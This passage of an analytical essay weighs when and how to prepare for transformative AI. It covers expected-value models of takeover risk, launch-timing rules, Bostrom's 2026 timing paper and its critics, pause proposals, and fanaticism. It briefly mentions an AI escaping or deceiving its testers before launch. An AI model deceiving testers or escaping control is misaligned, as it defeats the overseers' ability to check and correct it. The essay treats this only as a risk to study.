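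MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two kinds of impact. Let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, and *V* the value of the future if it does. If the future is worth nothing after a takeover, its expected value is *P* × *V*. Work that makes a takeover less likely has "takeover impact", equal to *V* times the increase in *P*. Work that improves the future after humanity avoids a takeover, for instance by preventing a coup, has "trajectory impact", equal to *P* times the increase in *V*.

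This is close to the earlier formula for preparation, except that the value of surviving may now differ between scenarios. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Probability | Reduction in takeover risk | Value of the future | Gain, ignoring value | Gain, including value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 20% | 2 points | 0.6 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| AI arrives late | 80% | 0.4 points | 1.0 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |

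The same effort reduces risk five times as much in the early scenario, and the late scenario is only four times as likely. Someone who looks only at risk would therefore work on the early scenario. But if humanity survives an early arrival, the future is worth only 0.6 times as much as after a late one, so work on the late scenario has the higher expected value. The two would be equal if the early future were worth 0.8 times as much.

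MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V* for the three dates, treating it as the probability of reaching a future close to the best possible one. They calculated it by multiplying four probabilities: that humanity avoids a situation in which fewer than twenty people control nearly all resources, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society then avoids serious mistakes in working out what it values and in bargaining between rival views.

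| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more with AI in 2035 than in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. Taylor's 2045 figure contains a small mistake. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, so the future is worth about 75% more with AI in 2035 than in 2045, rather than the 93% in the note. The ranking of the dates doesn't change.

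If the late scenario in the invented example is 2035, the value of the early future would be 0.78 using Taylor's ratio and 0.65 using MacAskill's. The early scenario would then score 0.0031 with Taylor's ratio, almost the same as the late scenario's 0.0032, and 0.0026 with MacAskill's.

### Why might 2035 be better than 2027 or 2045?

MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve more slowly after a late start, which would give institutions more warning of each problem and more time to use AI to solve it. People would also have had longer to study the problems. But a later start makes it more likely that China leads, and they think an authoritarian government is more likely to concentrate power. It also leaves more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could strike before very advanced AI can help prevent one.

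Taylor's figures for concentrated power show how this favours the middle date, 2035, when the total risk is lowest, at about 20%. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead and a 22% chance that a tiny group then seizes control, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it gets one, which adds 5 points. By 2045, the American contribution has fallen to about 2.5 points, but the Chinese contribution has risen to 25.

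The 50% figure for China is a guess and may be too high. If we assume instead that a Chinese lead carries the same risk as an American lead in the same year, Taylor's estimate rises to 0.31 for 2035 and about 0.20 for 2045. The estimate for 2035 is still higher because she also thinks good values and careful reflection are less likely in 2045, again partly because of China.

MacAskill and Taylor don't put much weight on the result. They started out expecting later dates to have better futures, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future. That seems right, since the idea could be correct even if every estimate in the table is wrong.

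MacAskill's estimates of *V* are also a quarter of Taylor's or less, except for 2045. This makes little difference when comparing dates, but it matters when choosing between raising *P* and raising *V*. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover if AI arrives in 2035. Raising *V* by one percentage point then adds 0.8 points to the total. Raising *P* by one point adds 0.27 on Taylor's figures and only 0.07 on MacAskill's. Someone who shares MacAskill's pessimism about the future after survival has a strong reason to work on improving it, unless a point of *V* is far harder to gain than a point of *P*.

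Forethought's recommendations differ by audience. Experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent a takeover, and can start immediately, should probably concentrate on early arrival. For that to be the better choice, they need to reduce risk by only 29–54% more there than they could in 2035. Funders should focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly, and because a slower transition might let them hire AI researchers in large numbers. People trying to improve the future after survival should tentatively focus on 2045. MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether they could improve it more by then, but they think humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover, so any improvement is more likely to matter.

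They also raise a consideration that weakens the last point. Developers train current systems on human writing, which may make it relatively easy to teach those systems human values. If AI arrives later, developers may have switched to methods that are harder to make safe.

### The case for preparing for early AI

In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked whether he should give plans for early AI more weight than its probability justified, since fewer people would have worked on safety by then. One of the answers suggested that safety might also be neglected if AI took a very long time, because people would have lost interest and dismissed those who had warned about it. Neglect would then be a reason to favour plans for very early or very late AI over plans for dates in between.

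Another reason to focus on preparing for early AI is that this work can't be postponed. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifteen, and a hundred people work on making it safe. If they spend the first five years preparing only for early arrival, that scenario gets 500 person-years of work. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they can spend the next ten years preparing for late arrival, which gets 1,000 person-years, twice as much, even though they ignored it at first.

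This works only if people can do the later preparation in the last ten years. Delaney points out that some projects can't be hurried. An international agreement may need many steps in sequence, and a movement grows from the members it already has. If a treaty takes twelve years to negotiate, the team in the example has to start within the first three. But slow research may not be wasted if AI arrives early. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme could give capable AI systems a direction to follow when they take over safety research.

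People disagree about how growth in the field affects the comparison. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people and much of the money for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. They count this in favour of later dates, because the community could do more. But each person would also be a smaller part of the effort, as in the neglect argument. Growth increases the leverage of an individual or a donor only if their own skills or money grow faster than the field.

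In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks governments and the public should do more to prepare for early AI, but worries that specialists may already be betting on it too heavily. His median date is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range runs from three years to a century. In August, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Ord still held to 2038 but couldn't rule out such AI arriving within the next nine months.

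Ord's main example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He accepts that he might regret writing it, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists planning to minimise regret, rather than to do the most good, as a common mistake.

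The 80% figure assumes that influence is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Ord adds that neglect can make work on early AI worth more, sometimes by enough to outweigh the chance that AI arrives late. Suppose effort is worth three times as much if AI arrives within five years. The 20% chance of early arrival then counts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the 80% chance of later arrival for 0.8, so the book misses 43% of the available value rather than 20%. It could still be the best choice for someone whose next best project is only half as good. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for AI.

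### How much does the leverage estimate matter?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that most people should focus on scenarios where AI comes early. He argued that fewer people are working on the problem now, that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and that early scenarios are more dangerous, which he thinks usually gives effort more leverage. He also expected work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if it came early. The objection he took most seriously was that much of the effort should go to improving the future if humanity survives, and that this work might have more leverage if AI comes later.

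*Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post from the blog Multiplier, turns some of these arguments into numbers. It starts from "decision importance", the share of important decisions about AI that fall in each period. Greenblatt put only 15% of decision importance before 2029, although he saw a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by September 2028, because important decisions continue after such a milestone. The post then multiplies each share by a rough estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

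| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from survey answers to a slightly different question, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong. Swapping the 3 and the 1/3 would lower the period before 2029 to 3% and raise the period after 2036 to 71%. The calculation also doesn't separate when decisions are made from when AI arrives. The multiplier of 3 is meant for worlds in which AI arrives early, but some important decisions before 2029 will happen in worlds where it arrives late.

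Even so, a multiplier much smaller than three may be enough to change a practical decision. Multiplier gives the example of someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On decision importance alone, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Multiplying the 15 for 2027 and 2028 by 3 raises the score for going straight to work to 90. The two options tie at a multiplier of only 1.2, so this person could decide to skip the degree without believing anything very dramatic about early AI.

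Probability estimates can change as much as leverage does. In April, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses unstable. That change nearly doubles the weight the scenario should get when allocating effort, even if its leverage stays the same.

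Delaney leans towards planning for an arrival around the 30th percentile, the date by which advanced AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance by the end of the current US presidential term, so on that forecast Delaney's rule means planning for early 2029. On Ord's own forecast, the same rule means planning for some time between 2031 and 2038.

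Two of the arguments that Delaney collects lead to opposite priorities. "Firefighting" applies when overall risk is low. Most of that risk probably comes from unusually early AI, so effort should go to the early scenario. Suppose an early arrival has a 20% chance and a 40% risk, while a late one has an 80% chance and a 5% risk. The early scenario then contributes 8 of the 12 percentage points of total risk. "Playing to your outs" applies when risk is very high. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving an early arrival and a 10% chance of surviving a late one, nearly all the worlds where it survives are late ones, so effort should go to the late scenario.

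Both arguments look at where a particular outcome happens, but leverage depends on where effort can change the outcome. Most of the risk could lie in worlds where AI arrives early and effort can't prevent catastrophe, and most of the surviving worlds could be safe without extra effort. Firefighting does set a limit, though, because if late AI carries a 5% risk, work can reduce that risk by at most 5 percentage points.

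### From dates to rival technologies

A funder comparing designed AI with emulation can likewise multiply probability, risk reduction and the value of surviving. The neglect argument also applies, since very few people work specifically on emulation. But two arguments for favouring early AI apply only when the scenarios differ in when AI arrives.

People who prepare for AI in 2029 can prepare for later dates if it doesn't arrive, so the later scenario can wait. That argument doesn't apply to the choice between designed AI and emulation, because once designed AI exists, it is too late to prepare for emulation to come first. The exception is if progress on designed AI stalls visibly and leaves time to change plans.

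Work also transfers less well between technologies than between early and late versions of the same one. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and work aimed at early AI keeps half its effect if AI arrives late. The expected value of that work is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its full effect, three times what it would be without transfer. Safety research on today's AI might transfer this well to the AI of 2035. Rules about who may copy an emulated mind would do almost nothing to make designed AI safe. A treaty on inspections might help with both technologies.

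Forethought's preference for 2035 doesn't carry over to the choice between designed AI and emulation, because it comes from guesses about American coups, Chinese power and the speed of AI progress. Anyone comparing the futures that follow designed AI and emulation would have to estimate them separately, including any harm from competition between emulations.

Some supporters of human intelligence amplification favour reprogenetics, which means engineering the genes that children inherit. They hope that much more intelligent people could reduce the risk from AI. Like supporters of emulation, they have had to answer the objection that AI will probably arrive before their work can help, in this case within a decade or two. A 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics replies that nobody should be so confident about the date, and that the work has a large benefit even if AI probably does come soon. *New cause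 area* adds that the main hope on short timelines is a pause in AI development. Humanity would still need a way out of the pause, and having one in 40 years instead of 50 would matter.

We can estimate how much a ten-year speedup would matter using the earlier model, in which a pause has a constant chance of collapsing. The speedup helps only if the pause would have collapsed between year 40 and year 50. The chance of that is at most about 8%, when pauses last 45 years on average, and about 1% when they last ten. These figures assume that a pause happens and that more intelligent people would use the time well. The speedup compares favourably with the nine days that $100 million might gain for emulation, but the ten years are an assumption about what a whole field could achieve, not an estimate of what a grant would buy.

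### Planning for convenient worlds

The argument that effort makes a difference only in undecided worlds is easy to misuse. A researcher may reason that a plan matters only if governments agree to a pause, and so assume that they will. If the plan also needs emulation to work within a few years, the researcher assumes that too. Each added assumption lowers the chance that all of them hold, though it looks harmless because the plan would achieve nothing in worlds where the assumption is false.

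Suppose a plan works only if four independent conditions hold, each with a 30% chance, and would then reduce existential risk by ten percentage points. All four hold with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, so the expected reduction is about 0.08 points. A more ordinary project with a 50% chance of reducing risk by half a point has an expected reduction of 0.25 points, about three times as much. A researcher can ignore the scenarios where the plan fails when working out its details, but not when deciding whether to pursue it.

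Conditions often depend on each other, which can make a plan worthwhile. If governments careful enough to agree on a pause would probably also handle emulation carefully, the later conditions become more likely once the first one holds. With a 30% chance for the first condition and 70% for each of the other three, the plan works 10.3% of the time and gains just over one point, but the 70% figures need to be justified.

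In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people who thought humanity was probably doomed against basing their plans on unlikely but comforting assumptions. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, accepted the warning but offered a different attitude, taken from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. The reply distinguishes assuming something because it is comforting from working on something that must go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

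The distinction is sound but hard to apply. Commenters on the reply objected that a card player can count the outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes there is only one may take reckless risks for it and spoil others they hadn't noticed. A hundred people who each pick a different out may also work against each other. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make this kind of assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. This rule of thumb agrees with the arithmetic, since a scenario that depends on one 30% assumption is still worth considering, while one that depends on four usually isn't.

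A plan can also do harm in the scenarios that the planner ignores. Someone who funds brain research and considers only the scenarios where a halt gives emulation time to arrive will overlook the far likelier ones, where the research mainly helps developers build neuromorphic AI.

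## How much catastrophe risk is worth accepting to avoid a delay?

Safer paths are often slower. Emulation will probably take decades longer to develop than designed AI, and designed AI would probably be safer if its developers took more time. But people die while they wait, and a war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity's prospects before the safer technology arrives. A comparison of the paths therefore has to include the expected harm from delay as well as each technology's own catastrophe risk.

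### Step risk and state risk

Humanity faces a step risk once, when it goes through a transition such as the launch of superintelligence. It faces a state risk as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear weapons and no reliable defence against engineered pandemics. Waiting usually lowers the step risk, because researchers have more time to make the technology safe, but each year of waiting adds a year of state risk. A successful launch might end most of the state risk.

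Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity could launch designed AI now at a 30% risk, or hold out for thirty years and develop emulation, with a risk of 10% on the whole of that path. If the state risk is *s* a year, the chance of getting through the thirty years is *e*^(−30*s*). Waiting is safer if

0.9 × *e*^(−30*s*) > 0.7

which means that *s* must be below 0.84% a year. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, waiting gives humanity an 87% chance of survival instead of 70%. With a state risk of 1%, the chance is only 67%, and choosing the safer technology has made humanity less safe. The example also assumes that nobody else launches designed AI during the thirty years, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

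### When to stop waiting

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to launch a single technology. Let the step risk be *r*, and let safety research cut it by a fraction *g* of its current level each year. Waiting a little longer removes step risk at a rate of *gr*. It also adds state risk at a rate of *s*, but this only matters in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *s*(1 − *r*). It is worth waiting as long as *gr* is larger than *s*(1 − *r*), and the two are equal when

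*r* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *g*)

The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula. It affects how long the wait is, but not how much risk to accept at the end of it.

If *g* is 5% and *s* is 0.1%, the rule is to launch when the step risk has fallen to 2.0%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 46 years. These numbers are invented too, and the answer depends heavily on them. If *s* were 0.5%, the rule would be to launch at a step risk of 9.1%, after about 16 years.

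Someone who counts only people alive today has another reason to hurry, because those people are also dying of ordinary causes. If about 1% of them die each year, the yearly loss from waiting rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The acceptable step risk is then 18%, and the wait is about two years.

| Wait | Step risk at launch | Humanity survives | A person alive today lives through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
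| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 18.1% | 81.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 years | 12.1% | 87.0% | 78.7% |
| 20 years | 7.4% | 90.8% | 74.3% |
| 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% | 59.1% |
| 80 years | 0.4% | 92.0% | 41.3% |

Most of the benefit to humanity comes from the early years of waiting. Waiting 20 years instead of 46 lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than three percentage points, so the exact date matters much less than whether anyone waits at all. For a person alive today, waiting two years adds almost nothing to the chance of survival, and waiting 46 years lowers it by 21 percentage points.

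This simplified model ignores the value of life before launch. It counts someone who lives another 45 years and dies just before a successful launch the same as someone killed tomorrow by a failed launch. The model also assumes that a successful launch ends the state risk. Emulation wouldn't do that if humanity still had to get through the arrival of designed AI.

### What a delay costs if future people count

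The two right-hand columns of the table correspond to two views in ethics. An impersonal view counts the interests of everyone who might ever live, while a person-affecting view, as used here, counts only those of people who already exist.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom takes the second view, which surprised many readers because he is best known for the first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. For example, suppose a surviving civilisation could flourish for a billion years, all equally good. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

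On this view, the only serious downside of waiting is the existential risk that builds up in the meantime. A war from which humanity fully recovered would barely count, though it would matter a great deal to people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave disasters of this kind as another reason why the person-affecting view favours an earlier launch.

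### A threshold of 97%

Bostrom's 2026 paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying might fall to about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

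(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 98.6%. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery that might kill the patient on the table, where refusing the operation also leads to death, only later.

The threshold depends on superintelligence adding centuries of life. If it added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the acceptable risk would be 33%. The threshold also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If one survivor in ten got it and the rest lived out their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold 77%, but nine-tenths of people would be taking the risk with no benefit. The calculation also values a failed launch at zero, but one commenter objected that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude.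 If failure were valued at minus 1,400 years of healthy life, the threshold would fall to 49%.

People may also care less about a year of life in the distant future than about the next year. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3% a year. At this rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the original 40 are worth about 18. This lowers the highest catastrophe risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching from 97% to 44%.

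### How long would Bostrom wait?

Launching now or never are not the only options, and most of the paper is about how long to wait. In its basic timing model, the step risk falls by a constant fraction each year, as in the rule above, but years lived before the launch also count. If *m* is the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *n* is the chance after it, the best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to

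(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *g*)

The only difference from the earlier rule is the *n*, which is included because life before the launch has value. In the earlier example for people alive today, including it lowers the acceptable risk from 18% to 17% and lengthens the wait from about two years to about three and a half. The change is small because a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, which is much longer than any life before the launch. If it gave them 200 years instead, the wait would be 14 years.

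The next table gives the delays Bostrom calculates for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. Each column after the first adds an assumption to those of the previous column.

| Starting risk | Years of life only | 3% discount rate | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years lose value as life gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
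| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

The extra assumptions pull in different directions and change these delays by only a few years. They matter much more when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the basic model recommends launching at once, and adding the discount rate changes this to a wait of 29 years. (One published figure is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years in the basic model. A commenter calculated 31.4 years, and the formula above gives the same.)

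A short delay can leave a lot of risk. In the last column, the risk starts at 50% and is still about 21% at launch. On the impersonal view, with a state risk of 0.1% a year and the same rate of safety progress, it would be worth waiting until the launch risk was below 1%.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. That rate would rise only gradually as the people now alive grew older. If we use 1% instead of 2.5% and keep the rest of the basic model, the recommended wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eight and a half years. So even for someone who accepts Bostrom's ethical starting point, much of the apparent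 urgency comes from the assumption of a uniform 2.5% death rate.

### Pausing at the end

In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects researchers to make moderate progress until a superintelligent system exists, very fast progress once they can study it and use it in their work, and then slow progress after the easy problems are solved.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months after the system is finished, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to pause for those 16 months and then launch, at a risk of about 20%. Bostrom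 sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in the model it is also best, for most starting risks, to speed up the first five years if possible and reach the productive period sooner.

The burst of progress is an assumption. It seems plausible that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more. Keeping a finished system before launch is also dangerous, because someone could steal it, or it could escape or deceive its testers. The advice to hurry also requires developers to stop once they have built the system, when launching it would be most profitable.

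Testing could improve on any fixed delay. If each test gives some information about the danger, developers can launch soon after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones. In Bostrom's simulations, testing raises expected value in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing is useful only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

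Waiting much longer would also make sense if better medicine cut the yearly chance of dying to 0.07% before the launch. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 80% and a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause would then be 22 years. A critic in the online discussion complained that Bostrom admits this but never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch but had been slow so far. He gave no probability, so in his main results he in effect treats the chance as zero.

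### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild. The commenter concluded that the first option must be even worse.

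Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. People who care about equality might also object that the second deal leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing, whereas in the first everyone shares the same fate.

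The commenter answered that the comparison works equally well at lower risks. A launch at a 20% risk corresponds to killing one person in five so that the others can live much longer. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the more detailed models. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is a better reply, but it applies more easily to a government that declines to ban AI than to a company that launches a system it believes has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. His paper also labels its thresholds "acceptable AI-risk", so the commenter's reading, which Bostrom rejected, has some basis in the paper.

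### Would every generation postpone again?

The same commenter suspected an infinite regress. Suppose the best wait under the model is three years. A year later, the people then alive would again have about 40 years left on average, so the best wait would presumably be three years again, and nobody would ever launch.

This regress doesn't happen in the basic model. The best time to launch depends on the step risk, which has fallen during the year, so the best wait is now two more years. The regress occurs only if the risk fails to fall as predicted, or if people keep discovering that it was higher than they thought. In either case, waiting longer may be the right response to the evidence.

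In another footnote, Bostrom discusses a more realistic version, in which the people who decide on the launch may always belong to a group that would rather wait a few decades, such as healthy people in middle age. After those decades, others like them have taken over and have the same reasons to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant power or an international body might keep postponing the launch.

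### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a statistician who has long written about AI risk, attacks the ethical basis of the paper. He calls its single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He also objects that it reduces what those people want to their own well-being, when many of them care about future generations. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy.

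Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, since a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of his paper. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethical position, but he doesn't claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He finds it useful to work out what each part implies, and his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. He says that concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting, while concern for parents and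 grandparents favours hurrying. He adds that one can analyse how a decision would affect people without settling who ought to make it.

These replies are a better justification for writing the paper than for its wording. The abstract opens with the comparison to surgery, stated without qualification, and only then specifies which people the analysis counts. Häggström expects Bostrom to fall back on the narrower claim whenever anyone challenges the broader one.

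A different commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people by supposing that everyone alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this modest concern for the future lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%.

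### What if AI makes people richer rather than longer-lived?

The economist Charles Jones studies a related problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and the planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lowers mortality.

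A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and growth stops when the planner switches it off. Suppose also that people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of growth is worth a tenth of a year's consumption, but the extinction risk takes away, in expectation, a hundredth of the value of a year of life. The planner should therefore switch the AI off when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption.

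How soon that happens depends on how people value extra money. If doubling their consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. In the second case, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 14%, because people who already live well gain little from more money.

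Longer lives are different because in this model each extra year is worth as much as any other. If the AI doubled life expectancy, the planner could accept a one-off risk of up to 50% for that benefit alone. Bostrom's 97% also comes from longer lives, so someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should accept far less risk than he does, even if they agree with him about whose interests count.

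### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

People who want to slow AI down disagree widely about how long to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global ban with no time limit, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually. The AI Futures Project calls for a delay until 2040, or about 14 years. Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead even faster. Amodei has since asked for more time, but only a year or two.

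The invented example in the first table shows why these proposals might differ. A two-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival and, very slightly, the prospects of people alive today, so it can be justified under both ethical views. A 14-year delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 88.8% but lowers a living person's chance of seeing a successful launch to 77.2%, so whether it is justified depends on which view one holds.

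All of these gains depend on safety research continuing during the delay. If it stopped, humanity would lose 0.2 points from a two-year delay and a living person would lose 1.7. If Bostrom is right that research is most productive once the system exists, a developer who can wait only one or two years should do so after building the system. The leading developer could do this alone by using up its lead, but he estimates current leads at a few months. For evenly matched rivals, such as the United States and China, he suggests an agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

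Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to military projects or to less cooperative countries. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be sudden and harder to control. A critic replied that several of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop work on hardware and algorithms. That would make a sudden jump less likely, but it would need stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement adds to another of Bostrom's worries, that a temporary ban could become permanent.

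On the impersonal view, a ban that became permanent could itself be an existential catastrophe. In the example, a 14-year delay would then do more harm than good if it had more than about a 10% chance of becoming permanent. A two-year delay gains much less, so a chance of just over 2% would cancel its benefit.

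## Can the comparison be trusted when probabilities are tiny and stakes enormous?

A 1% chance of 100 units of value has an expected value of 1, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ units has an expected value of 1,000. A funder who ranks paths by expected value can therefore place one that almost certainly won't happen above all the likely ones, as long as its imagined value is large enough. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such results "fanaticism".

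Most probabilities in this subject are larger than one in a trillion, but some are small enough to raise the problem. The $100 million emulation grant discussed earlier would reduce existential risk by an estimated 0.03 basis points, or three in a million. At that rate, a $2,000 donation would have about a six in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

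To avoid ending up with this ticket, a person has to refuse at least one trade, even though each offers vastly more for almost the same chance. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that permit such a refusal "timid". On a "reckless" theory, it is right to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this aside.

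One way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. "Emulation arrives first" may have a 10% chance, but we could split it into a billion detailed scenarios, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes of a choice, at the top and bottom of the range, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely we describe outcomes, but it still gives far too much weight to which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can be worth more than any certain benefit, while a chance of 0.9 in 100,000 counts for almost nothing.

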